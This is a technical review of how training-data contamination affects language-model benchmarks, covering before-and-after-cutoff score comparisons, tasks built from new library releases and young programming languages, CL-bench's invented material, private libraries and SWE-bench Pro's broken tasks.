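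Scores were on average 2.19 percentage points higher after the cutoff than before it (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78), so there was no general decline. Zhang and colleagues calculated this average from 16 comparisons, one for each model in each subject. Scores rose in 14 of them. The two exceptions were in mathematics, where Llama-3.3-70B's score fell by 5.2 points and o3-mini's fell by 3.5.

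Contamination can't explain why scores rose after the cutoff. The later questions may have been a little easier, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the growing number of new papers may include more trivial ones. If so, the easier questions could have hidden a real drop of a few points. The confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 comparisons as independent even though all eight models answered the same questions.

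Comparing two models with different cutoffs could correct for the difference in difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 has a cutoff of October 2023 and its successor has a cutoff of July 2024, so only the successor could have trained on papers from the months between. Zhang and colleagues report averages for the months before and after each model's own cutoff, but these averages don't isolate the papers that only the successor could have seen.

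They next made fill-in-the-blank questions from papers in the same collection by removing five meaningful terms from each abstract. On 400 of the papers, accuracy after the cutoff was 0.7 points lower for o4-mini, 1.5 points lower for Llama-4-Scout and 2.3 points lower for Gemini-2.0-Flash. Llama-4-Scout's score rose slightly on one of the two automatic measures of word overlap. On papers from an earlier test called RealMath, the scores of three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

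The first set of drops is too small to support the sharp contrast that Zhang and colleagues describe. Even if the 2,000 blanks were independent and half came from each side of the cutoff, the standard error of each difference would be about 2 points. The drops on the RealMath papers are larger and more consistent, and provide most of the evidence for decay on fill-in-the-blank questions.

In the next experiment, the researchers had o4-mini change the story, variable names and test values of 400 LiveCodeBench problems while keeping each solution the same. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in a list that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4 showed a clear decay on the reworded problems, but the researchers present this result as a graph and don't give the size of the change.

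They also tried multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia, rewording the questions but keeping the answer options. The table shows the change in score after the cutoff, in percentage points.

| | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 | −4.99 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 |

Rewording reduced the decay in all three models but did not reliably remove it. About two-thirds remained in GPT-4o-mini, which had by far the largest decay.

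### Tracing answers back to training documents

Zhang and colleagues used influence functions to find out why the wording mattered. These functions estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more in training. They compare the direction in which the document moves the model's weights with the direction that would make the answer more likely, adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each change.

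The method requires access to the training data, so the study used OLMo2-7B, an open model whose developers publish it. The questions covered 40 papers from that data, with one fill-in-the-blank question and one reasoning question about each. For every question, the study ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by estimated influence.

| The source paper ranked | Fill-in-the-blank | Model-written |
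|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| In the top three | 100% | 25% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model clearly recalled the papers for the fill-in-the-blank questions, but much less so for the others. But a fill-in-the-blank question copies most of an abstract word for word, so the document containing that abstract should rank highly. The table also doesn't show whether the model answered correctly, and a document can influence an answer without making it right.

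The source paper ranked first out of 10,000 documents for 7 of the 40 model-written questions (17.5%). Chance alone would almost never produce even one such match, so the questions were still linked to their sources, though more weakly than before.

### Blocked recall or hidden recall

Zhang and colleagues think that models can no longer recall the source once another model has transformed it into new questions. If that's right, evaluators could repair a contaminated test by having a model reword it. But memory may still help with reworded questions in a way that the before-and-after comparison fails to detect. Zhang and colleagues warn that a lack of decay doesn't prove a lack of contamination.

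Evidence from controlled training supports the second possibility, at least for factual questions. In Kirchenbauer's experiment with fictional events, training on the source documents raised accuracy even though a model had written the questions. In Spiesberger's experiment, training on reworded items from one half of a test also raised scores on the other half, which suggests how the effect could stay hidden. If practice on old problems helps equally with new problems of the same type, it will inflate scores on both sides of the cutoff, and the comparison will show no drop.

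Models may have had little memorised material to draw on for the reasoning questions about research papers. The fill-in-the-blank questions came from abstracts, which many websites copy, while the reasoning questions came from theorems that may appear only in the full text. A model could therefore have memorised a paper's abstract but not its theorem. Even a model that had memorised the theorem would need several steps of reasoning to reach the answer, and misused theory or formulas caused about half of the 500 errors that the researchers inspected.

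The LiveCodeBench result doesn't have this weakness, because the reworded problems have the same solutions as the originals. It's the best evidence that rewording can block recall. A model may have stored a solution with the exact wording of its problem, and fail to recall it when the wording changes. To confirm this, one would need the scores behind the graph. If rewording blocked recall, GPT-4o's score should have fallen on the older problems and stayed about the same on the newer ones.

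Researchers could test whether rewording the questions prevents recall by training two copies of a small model, one with the source papers and one without, and giving both the reworded questions. If the copy trained on the papers does better, the rewording has not prevented recall.

Rewording questions about product documentation probably does little to reduce the effect of contamination, since a model that has learned a list of alarm codes can answer questions about them in any wording. Rewording may work better for long tasks whose solutions a model has memorised as a whole, such as a published repair procedure for a particular fault.

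### When newer models don't score higher

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand computer science papers, with questions based on exchanges between the papers' reviewers and authors. The papers were already public, so the models may have trained on them. Chen and colleagues argue that memorisation is not the main reason for the scores, because newer models would then do steadily better. GPT-5 scored 68.2% on their combined measure of correctness and completeness, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored lower.

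This pattern doesn't rule out memorisation. A later cutoff gives a model no extra exposure to papers that were already in its predecessor's training data, so two successive models may have memorised the same papers equally well. Their scores can still differ for other reasons, such as how fully they answer or how their developers changed post-training. GPT-5.2 could have memorised more than GPT-5 and still score lower because it leaves out details that the graders look for. Steady gains wouldn't have proved memorisation either, since newer models usually reason better too.

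Chen and colleagues have better arguments. They supply the paper with each question, and many questions require evidence from several sections. They also rewrote the original exchanges so that a model couldn't simply repeat them. These measures make verbatim recall less useful, but a model that remembers a paper may still understand it more easily.

Chen and colleagues also reserved papers from 2024 for the final test. This helps with models whose training ended before those papers came out, but a model with a 2025 cutoff could have trained on all of them. A closed-book test would show how much each model already knew. They could then add papers from after the newest model's cutoff and use an older model to check whether the new questions are harder.

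## Tasks built on documentation released after the cutoff

Comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff can reveal that memory helped it, but the older tasks stay contaminated. Evaluators can avoid them by using only tasks whose source material first became public after the model's training ended. Software libraries are a good source of such tasks because their developers publish dated release notes and evaluators can check an answer by running the code.

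### From release notes to tasks

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, built 270 tasks from updates to popular Python libraries such as NumPy and SciPy:

1. They chose library versions released after December 2023, which they took to be later than the training data of all 11 models they tested.
2. GPT-5 mini read the release notes and sorted the changes into three types. The final set has 45 deprecations, where the developers remove a function or mark it for removal and recommend a replacement. Another 128 are modifications, which change an existing function's name, inputs or output, and 97 are additions, which introduce a new function.
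3. They collected the official documentation for each change and dropped changes that had none.
4. Two of the researchers checked every entry by hand.
5. Each model had to write a short program that used the updated function. The prompt described the change and either included the documentation or left it out.
6. They ran each program in the exact library version that introduced the change.

The second step can go wrong because documentation sometimes lags behind the software. The machine-learning library PyTorch has included `torch.Size` since its earliest releases, but *LibEvoBench* reports that the official documentation first listed it in July 2024. An evaluator who compared only the documentation would have counted it as new. Installing the old version and checking for `torch.Size` would have caught the mistake.

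A task can also turn out not to depend on the change it was written for. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) has GPT-5.4 attempt each task without documentation, then runs the resulting program in both the old and new versions of the library. If it passes in both, the researchers drop the task, since a model can solve it without knowing about the change. A task that doesn't depend on the change can still survive this check if GPT-5.4 fails it for an unrelated reason.

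### Results for 11 models

When the prompt contained only a description of the change, an average of 74.64% of the programs made some use of the update, and 42.55% of those ran. With the full documentation, the figures rose to 92.87% and 66.36%.

The two executable rates exclude programs that didn't use the update, so they overstate how often a user would get working code. The next table, calculated from the study's published counts, gives the share of all attempts that both used the update and ran. In the last column, the prompt also included instructions to reason step by step and then check the resulting program, which Ashik and colleagues call self-reflection.

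| | Description only | With documentation | With documentation and self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecations | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Modifications | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| Additions | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| All changes | 34% | 58% | 67% |

Even these figures may overstate the models' ability, because a program can run and still give the wrong answer. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) measured both whether programs ran and whether their results were correct in FORM, a language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic calculations. On 44 tasks from a tutorial, the large open model GLM-5.3 wrote 24 programs that ran. It produced the right result on only 8 of the 41 tasks where the result could be checked.

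Ashik and colleagues report that reasoning and self-reflection improved the executable rate by 11.33%, which is a relative improvement from 66.4% to 73.9%. Self-reflection accounts for about 6 of the 7.5 percentage points gained.

The gain also varied widely between models. On additions, adding self-reflection to step-by-step reasoning raised the average for four models based on DeepSeek-R1 from 42% to 71%, while the other seven models averaged 77% with or without it. The self-reflection prompt instructs the model to check that its program is valid Python and follows the documentation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fixing ordinary mistakes, which the study doesn't separate from mistakes caused by outdated knowledge.

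### What went wrong

Even with documentation and self-reflection, 195 programs didn't use the update at all. GPT-5 mini sorted them by type of error, and its labels matched the researchers' on 45 of the 50 failures they labelled by hand. In 42.1% of these programs the tested model ignored the update, in 16.4% it used only the old function, and in 12.3% it mixed old and new. When the tested models failed to use a newly added function, they usually invented one that doesn't exist.

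In one example, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy added in June 2024. The model instead called the older function `numpy.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`.

Another 781 programs used the update but didn't run. Wrong parameters (the inputs to a function) caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about how the function behaves caused 16%. Nearly half (47.9%) were unrelated to the update, mostly syntax errors and similar mistakes.

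As Ashik and colleagues conclude, outdated patterns persist even when the prompt includes the new documentation, but the clear cases are rare. About 56 of the 2,970 attempts (2%) used the old function, alone or mixed with the new one. Some of the wrong parameters may also come from memory of an older version, but the study didn't check whether they would have worked there. One of its examples of hallucination looks more like a spelling mistake, since GPT-4o mini set a SciPy option to `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik`.

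*LibEvoBench* checks each wrong answer against the library's other versions. Most of the wrong function names existed in the right version but didn't fit the task. A persistent share of the wrong parameters would have been correct in a different version.

### Whether December 2023 was late enough

By their stated dates, seven of the 11 models have training data that ends before the December 2023 boundary. Meta released the three CodeLlama models in August 2023, the data for the three DeepSeek-Coder models ends before November 2023, and GPT-4o mini has a cutoff of October 2023.

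The other four are the DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which DeepSeek made by further training models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on text generated by its reasoning model R1. Ashik and colleagues give the distillations' cutoff as "late 2023", but Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and DeepSeek released the distillations in January 2025. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) lists a cutoff of March 2024 for Qwen 2.5 Coder, the programming model in the same family. That model may have newer data than the other Qwen2.5 models, so its cutoff doesn't prove that the distillations were trained on anything from 2024, but it makes "late 2023" doubtful. Most of the 270 updates came out before the distillations did.

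For these four models, the tasks aren't reliably post-cutoff, and some correct answers could be recall. The main result still holds for the remaining seven models, for which documentation raised the average executable rate from about 44% to 70%. There is also little sign that exposure helped the distillations. With documentation, 38% to 47% of their programs for newly added functions ran, compared with 71% to 78% for the other models.

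### What a model already knows about a new version

A new version of a familiar product is only partly new. *LibEvoBench* tracked three Python libraries over nine or ten versions each and found that between 29% and 67% of the functions, depending on the library, did not change across those versions. A test on the whole manual for the latest version would consist largely of questions about old material.

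Writing tasks only about the changes helps, but a model can still use old knowledge to solve some of them. When SciPy removed its `histogram` function, the replacement given in the release notes was NumPy's version, which had existed for years. Ashik and colleagues count 27 of the 45 deprecations as involving functions that predate December 2023. This probably explains why deprecation tasks have the highest success rate once the model has the documentation, since it often only needs to switch to another function it already knows.

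Knowledge from training can also lower a score. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems that each require a particular version of one of 26 Python libraries. One asks for a statistical function in PyTorch 1.9.0. PyTorch added a ready-made command for it in version 1.11. A model trained before that release couldn't know the command, but a later model may remember it, ignore the version number and write a program that fails.

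*GitChameleon 2.0* tests whether a model that has learned several versions of a library can distinguish between them, which matters to programmers who maintain older software. It isn't a post-cutoff test, since its library versions date from 2014 to 2023 and Misra and colleagues deliberately chose ones that most of their models would have seen in training.

The *GitChameleon 2.0* project page, updated for a 2026 conference, lists a best score of 51.2% for models answering directly (OpenAI's o1) and 59.4% for models given retrieved documentation (Claude 4 Sonnet). The page lists no model newer than 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. They also understate how much documentation could help, because the retrieval system found only about half of the relevant documents.

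### Additions and modifications

A model's training data can't cover a function that didn't exist when the model was trained, so everything about that function has to come from the prompt. For a modified function, what the model learned in training is mostly right but wrong about the part that changed. Documentation should therefore help more with new functions, and modified functions should produce more conflicts between the prompt and what the model learned in training.

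The results fit the first prediction. With only a description of the change, the average executable rate was lower for additions (37.5%) than for modifications (44.4%). Providing documentation reversed the order, raising the rate to 63.7% for additions and 58.2% for modifications. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, models without documentation also did worst on new features, solving 25% to 50% of those problems, compared with 55% to 65% of those where a function's behaviour had changed.

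The evidence for the second prediction is weaker. Ashik and colleagues describe modifications as the hardest type, but one model accounts for almost all of the difference in executable rates when documentation is supplied. CodeLlama-13B's rate on modifications fell from 41.9% to 14.3% with documentation, a drop they don't explain. Without that model, the averages are 62.6% for modifications and 62.9% for additions.

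The rate at which models used the update at all is better evidence. With documentation, they used 87% of modifications and 97% of additions. The gap may exist because models remembered the old version, or because a modification often affects only one optional parameter, which is easy to leave out of a working program. Renaming the library, as SE-Bench does, could help separate the two explanations. If models used the same change more often in a library with unfamiliar names, memory was probably interfering.

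Newer models also have trouble with functions that change. In *LibEvoBench*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on these than on unchanged functions. Stating the required version in the prompt made no measurable difference, but adding a description from the documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can use a new release should therefore supply a description of the change as well as the version number. But *LibEvoBench* tested the models without extended reasoning or tools, so a coding assistant that can look up the installed version may do better.

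### A revised medical guideline

Medical guidelines raise the same problems. In April 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that makes screening recommendations, published a new breast cancer guideline recommending that women at average risk have a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. The 2016 guideline had the same interval and upper age limit, but it recommended starting at 50 and left the decision to start earlier to the individual.

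The new guideline came out six months after GPT-4o mini's cutoff of October 2023, so a question about the starting age could serve as a post-cutoff test of that model. If the model answered "50" with the new guideline in the prompt, that would suggest it was using the old one. A question about how often to screen would be less useful because it would test nothing new.

An answer of "40" would be harder to interpret because the Task Force had published a draft with that new starting age in May 2023, five months before GPT-4o mini's cutoff, and newspapers covered it widely. Only details that first appeared in the final version are safely post-cutoff.

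Tasks based on a guideline are also harder to grade than software tasks, where the code can be run to check whether it works. A question about the starting age has a fixed answer, but if the task is to advise a particular patient, clinicians have to agree on which answers are acceptable.

### Languages with little public history

An evaluator can avoid most of what a model already knows by choosing an entirely new product. Giagnorio and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen 2.5 Coder and Qwen 3 on three sets of programming exercises that they had translated into two young languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Gleam reached version 1.0 in March 2024, and MoonBit's compiler became available in December 2024.

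On the hardest set, the models solved 59% to 89% of the exercises in Python and Java, but about 1% or less in Gleam and MoonBit. Two of the three sets came from HumanEval and MBPP, old tests whose answers the models may have memorised in other languages. Any memorisation didn't help much, as the models solved at most 20% of these exercises in Gleam and 18% in MoonBit, including trivial ones such as calculating the volume of a cube.

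Documentation helped much less than it had with the Python libraries. On the hardest set, retrieved passages from the official documentation raised GPT-4o's score from 1.0% to 2.2% in Gleam and from 0.9% to 6.1% in MoonBit. In case retrieval was missing important pages, the researchers also wrote a short manual covering everything the exercises required. With this manual in its prompt, Qwen 2.5 Coder solved only 1.8% of the hardest exercises in Gleam and 6.6% in MoonBit. Further training on public code and documentation helped far more, raising the scores to 26.1% in Gleam and 32.6% in MoonBit once the researchers had restored the model's ability to follow instructions.

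The models that Ashik and colleagues tested could already use Python and most of each library, so the documentation only had to supply one missing detail. With Gleam and MoonBit, the models had to learn the whole language from the prompt. This supports the warning about SE-Bench that an open-book score on a familiar design may not carry over to an unfamiliar one. But the four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may learn much more from a manual.

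The claim that the models hadn't seen these languages is better supported for MoonBit than for Gleam. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Qwen 2.5 Coder all have stated cutoffs well before the MoonBit compiler's release, and GitHub had only 7 MoonBit repositories before March 2024, compared with 560 for Gleam, which was public for years before version 1.0. Qwen 3 has no stated cutoff and came out after both releases, so it could have been trained on either language.

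Giagnorio and colleagues say they can't confirm that the languages were absent from the training data, but that any exposure was probably limited. The models' errors support this. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, as were up to 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In most established languages, the share was typically below 10%.

FORM is a much weaker example of an unseen language. Jos Vermaseren created it in 1984, and its manual and tutorials have been public for decades. Chargeishvili calls it a "genuine zero-shot language" because no model tested without documentation wrote a valid program for any of the 100 open-ended tasks. But on a third set of tasks, also without documentation, GLM-5.3 solved 7 of the 22 tasks whose results could be checked, GLM-5.2 solved 8, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved 9.

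Chargeishvili attributes the difference to the third set being closer to general symbolic programming. Even so, a model can't write a working FORM program without knowing some FORM, so these three must have learned some of it in training. The zeros show that the models couldn't use the language for many tasks, not that they had never seen it.

GLM-5.2 gave exactly the right output on 75.5% of 664 fully specified open-book tasks, in which the prompt included the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide. Some of that success may come from the model's training rather than from the guide.

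### How tasks expire

A task is post-cutoff only in relation to a particular model. When Ashik and colleagues published their study in April 2026, some of their material already predated the cutoffs of newer models. *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025) gives 30 September 2024 as the end of GPT-5's training data. NumPy 2.0.0 was released before that date, in June 2024, and SciPy 1.15.0 after it, in January 2025. The 270 tasks therefore include both material that GPT-5 may recall and material that is new to it. For Claude Fable 5.1, which has a cutoff of June 2026, none of the tasks are post-cutoff. Keeping the tasks private wouldn't have prevented this, because their source material is public, as in OpenAI's `edit_only` example.

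These tests often expire gradually. In *LibEvoBench*, accuracy on functions that change was lowest for the most recent library versions, and how close a version was to the model's cutoff didn't explain the decline. People keep writing code and tutorials for a version after it comes out, so each new generation of models may have trained on more material about it than the last. Scores on an ageing test can then rise for several years even if models get no better at learning from documentation.

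To refresh such a test, an evaluator has to repeat the whole procedure with newer releases, including the search for earlier public traces of each fact. Recent releases can be too few. In early December 2026, an evaluator testing Claude Fable 5.1 has only about five months of releases to work with, or three months counting from the model's release date, while Ashik and colleagues drew their 270 updates from well over a year of releases. A shorter period yields fewer tasks, which makes the results less precise unless the evaluator adds more libraries.

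Writing the tasks is also slow, because documentation doesn't come with ready-made questions, unlike the programming competitions that give LiveCodeBench a steady supply of new problems. Misra and colleagues spent more than 350 hours on the 328 problems in *GitChameleon 2.0*, or just over an hour each. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), which compares tests of this kind, doesn't mark *GitChameleon 2.0* as "live". *LibEvoBench* generates its questions, about 124,000 of them, automatically, so refreshing it would take much less work. But it only checks whether a model gives the right function name or parameters, and never runs the code.

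The new tasks may also be easier or harder than the old ones. The evaluator can again check this by testing an older model on both sets, provided it can't have been trained on either set's source material. That model has to stay available from one refresh to the next, so it helps to choose one with downloadable weights, which its developer can't withdraw.

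## Tasks built on documentation that was never published

A post-cutoff task becomes contaminated for newer models once they train on its source material. An unpublished task, whose source material has never been public, can stay uncontaminated much longer, because no crawl will contain the material until somebody publishes it. It is difficult to find documentation that no model has seen and that still resembles real documentation.

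### Where unseen material comes from

The most obvious way to build such a task is to invent a product. A model can't have been trained on the alarm codes of a pump that doesn't exist, so it can't recall them. It may still guess them correctly, because people who invent things borrow from what they know, as with the banshee question in RepLiQA. Invented manuals are probably also tidier than real ones. People can check a real manual by running the machine, but an invented pump has no behaviour except what its manual describes, so nobody can discover that the manual is wrong.

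Altering a real specification keeps more of the real detail. The evaluator takes an existing pump's manual, changes the alarm codes, some limits and perhaps the order of a few steps, and tests only what changed, since a model could still recall the rest. SE-Bench's renamed library is a mild version of this method, which changes only names, and here too memory of the original can lower the score. Bigger changes can also introduce mistakes. If the evaluator lowers the maximum pressure in one table but leaves the old figure in a worked example, a question about that limit has two defensible answers.

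A company's internal documents and code are the most realistic source for these tasks. A manufacturer that plans to launch a pump next spring already has an unpublished manual and can test models on it until the launch. But internal material is rarely all new. Internal code calls public libraries, and a new manual repeats much of the last one, so the evaluator still has to check when each fact was first published. Companies that agree to share their documents may also differ from those that refuse.

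Evaluators can also pay experts to make something new and keep it offline. For software, this could be a small, unreleased library that works, so evaluators can run the model's answers and check the documentation against the library's real behaviour. This rules out as much prior exposure as an invented product does. But it's expensive, and a library written for a test has no users, no bug reports and few of the odd compromises that real software accumulates over the years.

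### What went into CL-bench

CL-bench, which Dou and colleagues released in February 2026, is a large example of this kind of work. Experts obtained its material in three ways:

- They invented some of it, such as a legal system for a fictional country, complete with past cases, and a new programming language.
- They altered real material, for example by changing historical events, scientific definitions or technical specifications.
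- They used real material that models were unlikely to know, either because it was obscure or because it was new, such as recently released product manuals.

The test has 500 contexts, each a body of material included in the prompt, and 1,899 tasks based on them. The average input is about 10,400 tokens. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of expert work, or roughly 10,000 hours in total and just over five hours per task. The problems in *GitChameleon 2.0*, which used existing public libraries, took about one hour each.

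| Type of task | Contexts | Tasks | Solved by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from specialist knowledge, such as an invented legal system | 190 | 663 | 25.3% |
| Applying a set of rules, such as those of a new game | 140 | 566 | 23.7% |
| Following procedures, such as those in a product manual | 100 | 471 | 23.8% |
| Finding patterns in data, or working within a simulation | 70 | 199 | 18.1% |

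Each task comes with a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average, and a model solves the task only if its answer meets all of them. GPT-5.1 grades the answers. Dou and colleagues report that two other models agreed with its grades more than 90% of the time, and that people who checked 100 graded answers found it over 90% accurate. If these figures refer to whole tasks, they are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because fewer than one answer in five passes and a grader that failed every answer would be right more than 80% of the time.

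To check that the tasks depend on the supplied material, Dou and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without their contexts. It solved nine (0.9%). This is strong evidence that models need the context, but weaker evidence that the material was new to them. With all-or-nothing grading, a model could remember two-thirds of a manual and still solve nothing. Many requirements also concern instructions that appear only in the context, such as the format of the answer. The share of individual requirements that GPT-5.1 met without the context would be much better evidence of what it already knew.

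### The drone delivery task

One task uses software documentation for SkyNet Logistics, a drone delivery system that is almost certainly invented. The documentation covers logging in, navigation, payloads and safety. The model has to turn an operator's requests into pseudocode (a program outline in a strict format), using only functions in the documentation. It must refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative.

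The operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and demands that the model skip the safety checks by calling `force_launch_override()`, a function that doesn't exist. To answer well, the model must refuse and then set out a legal flight for that drone and destination, including the call to `Safety_request_airspace()` that the documentation requires.

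Gemini 3 Pro refused and correctly explained that the override wasn't in the documentation. But its alternative left out `Safety_request_airspace()` and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements, so it failed the task.

No model could have recalled the name `Safety_request_airspace()`, but a model without the documentation could still have done part of the task. It would probably have refused to skip safety checks on a hazardous flight, and it might have guessed that a drone needs permission to enter airspace.

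The all-or-nothing score also doesn't distinguish between the two omissions, which are different kinds of mistake. A model that leaves out the compulsory call has failed to learn from the documentation. But the operator's request included the drone's number and destination, so a model could omit those even if it knew the product well.

### CL-bench scores at launch and since

At launch, ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. Most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with contexts over 32,000 tokens. Many real manuals are longer than 32,000 tokens.

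More recently, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, reran GPT-5.1 at a lower reasoning setting and got 22.6%. The score rose to 28.1% when they had the model list the rules in the context that its answer would have to follow, write an answer, check it against the list and repair it. The same procedure raised Gemini 3 Pro from 16.1% to 22.3% and the small open model Qwen3.5-27B from 14.1% to 19.4%. All three models are much older or weaker than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so 28% is a poor guide to what current models can do.

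Zhong and colleagues also looked into why the scores were so low. GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements, and they describe most of its failures as near-misses. That description is a bit generous, because only 281 tasks, about a fifth of the failures, fell short by a single requirement, and their averages imply that a failed answer met about 64% of its requirements.

More usefully, they found that at least 55% of the requirements test whether a model follows local rules, while only 23% clearly test content and the rest are ambiguous. In one example, a model has to find gaps in a log of numbered events, and the context requires it to mark each gap with the exact words `Sequence_Gap_Warning`. A model that finds the gap but leaves out the warning fails. About three-quarters of these rules can't be worked out from the question alone, though nearly all can be traced to the context.

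A low score on CL-bench therefore partly reflects a failure to follow many small rules scattered through a long text. This matters to anyone who wants a model to work from a manual, but it isn't the same as failing to understand the product. Human scores on the same tasks would help, but Dou and colleagues didn't test any people, because the experts who wrote the material already know the answers and others may lack the background.

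### How the invented and the new material age

CL-bench can only be "contamination-free", as Dou and colleagues call it, for particular models. Its three kinds of material stop being safe from contamination at different times.

The newly released manuals were public from the start, so tasks based on them are ordinary post-cutoff tasks. The obscure material may have been public for years, and it is useful for testing only as long as models haven't retained it. The invented and altered material, by contrast, had no public source until Dou and colleagues published the whole dataset.

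Since February 2026, anyone assembling training data could have copied CL-bench's contexts, tasks and checklists. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both have later cutoffs, so either model's training data could include the whole benchmark. That would be direct contamination, because an invented legal system is no harder to memorise than a real one once it is in the training data. Developers may have filtered the dataset out, but outsiders can't easily check.

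*CL-bench*, a web page where the research group Epoch AI charts scores from the test's public leaderboard, describes the knowledge as deliberately absent from pre-training. This describes how Dou and colleagues chose the material, and may no longer be true of a model from late 2026. Before using CL-bench on a new model, an evaluator should repeat the test without the contexts, count the individual requirements the model meets, and analyze the invented and the newly released material separately. The published scores can't be used for that separate analysis because they group tasks by type, not by the origin of their material.

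Dou and colleagues could have limited the damage from contamination by choosing, say, 100 of the 500 contexts at random and keeping them offline. If a model then did much better on the public 400 than on the hidden 100, that would have suggested contamination.

### Private software libraries

Many companies have software libraries that only their own programmers use, and want models to write code with these libraries. Researchers have studied this task for longer than they have studied product manuals, although most of the libraries they called private were not.

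Zan and colleagues, who renamed NumPy and Pandas in a 2023 study, defined a private library as one that the model didn't see in training. They suggested imitating a programmer by having one model search the documentation for useful functions and another write the code. Later researchers put much of their effort into improving the search, assuming that a model could use the right page if it was in the prompt.

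Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, tested that assumption without making the models search for documentation. They wrote 187 problems for numba-cuda, a library for running Python code on graphics processors, and 169 for ndonnx, a library for numerical arrays. The models got no documentation in one condition, and in the other the prompt described exactly the functions that the solution needed. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt.

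| | numba-cuda, without | numba-cuda, with | ndonnx, without | ndonnx, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 13.1 | 15.9 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.6 | 18.0 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.9 | 44.2 | 28.0 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.0 | 39.0 | 27.2 | 37.9 |

Every model failed more than half of the problems even with perfect documentation. Zhang and colleagues emphasise how small the gains were. That is fair for numba-cuda, where scores rose by 5 to 9 points, but for ndonnx the documentation nearly doubled the scores of the two smallest models. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

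The scores without documentation are high for libraries that the models supposedly didn't know. Zhang and colleagues found that models could solve some problems in ordinary code without using the library. The models may also have been familiar with the libraries, since both are public and date from 2024, and numba-cuda continues code that had been part of the older Numba library for years. The tasks are therefore post-cutoff at best, and they partly cover old material.

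Zhang and colleagues give two examples of errors on ndonnx, both from DeepSeek-Coder. In the first, the task was to multiply every element of an array by a number. According to the documentation, at least one input to `multiply` must be an ndonnx array, but the model passed in ordinary data without converting it. In the second, the task was to replace the results of divisions by zero. The function `where` needs three inputs (a condition and two alternatives), but the model gave it only the condition.

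They see these as failures to use the documentation correctly, but recall may also be involved. NumPy has functions with the same names and would have accepted both calls, since its `multiply` takes ordinary data and its `where` works with a condition alone. The model may have been writing NumPy code under another library's name, much as Qwen3-8B wrote `zwc.mean` in SE-Bench. A truly private library can cause the same problem if its programmers modelled it on a public one, as they often do.

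Even with the complete documentation for the ndonnx library, DeepSeek-V3 often wrote faulty code. Zhang and colleagues had it write 200 practice problems with solutions. Of these, 46% had obvious errors when run, often because they called functions that don't exist, and 74% used fewer than four of the library's functions.

Training the models on practice problems worked better. Zhang and colleagues had models generate the problems from the documentation, discarded those that failed various checks, and trained the models on the rest. This raised scores by 14 to 32 points compared with giving the models no documentation. A company could do the same with its own library, but it could then no longer use that library to test how the trained model handles unfamiliar code.

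### SWE-bench Pro and its private code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, includes private code. Its 1,865 programming problems come from 41 software projects. Anyone can download the problems from 11 of these projects, while Scale AI withholds those from another 12. The remaining 18 projects belong to early-stage start-ups that agreed to let Scale AI use their code. For these, Scale AI publishes models' scores but not the problems.

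The private part of SWE-bench Pro uses fixes that never left start-ups' own systems, so a model is very unlikely to have trained on them. This guards against models recalling official fixes, which OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. Even so, OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI checked whether the 731 public tasks were sound after the best models' pass rate on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately from this process, and their review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about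 30% of the public tasks were broken.

The faults were of four main kinds. Some tests were too strict and some task descriptions left out requirements, both of which were already known problems in SWE-bench Verified. Some descriptions also pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth kind, tests that checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass, is the only one that raises scores.

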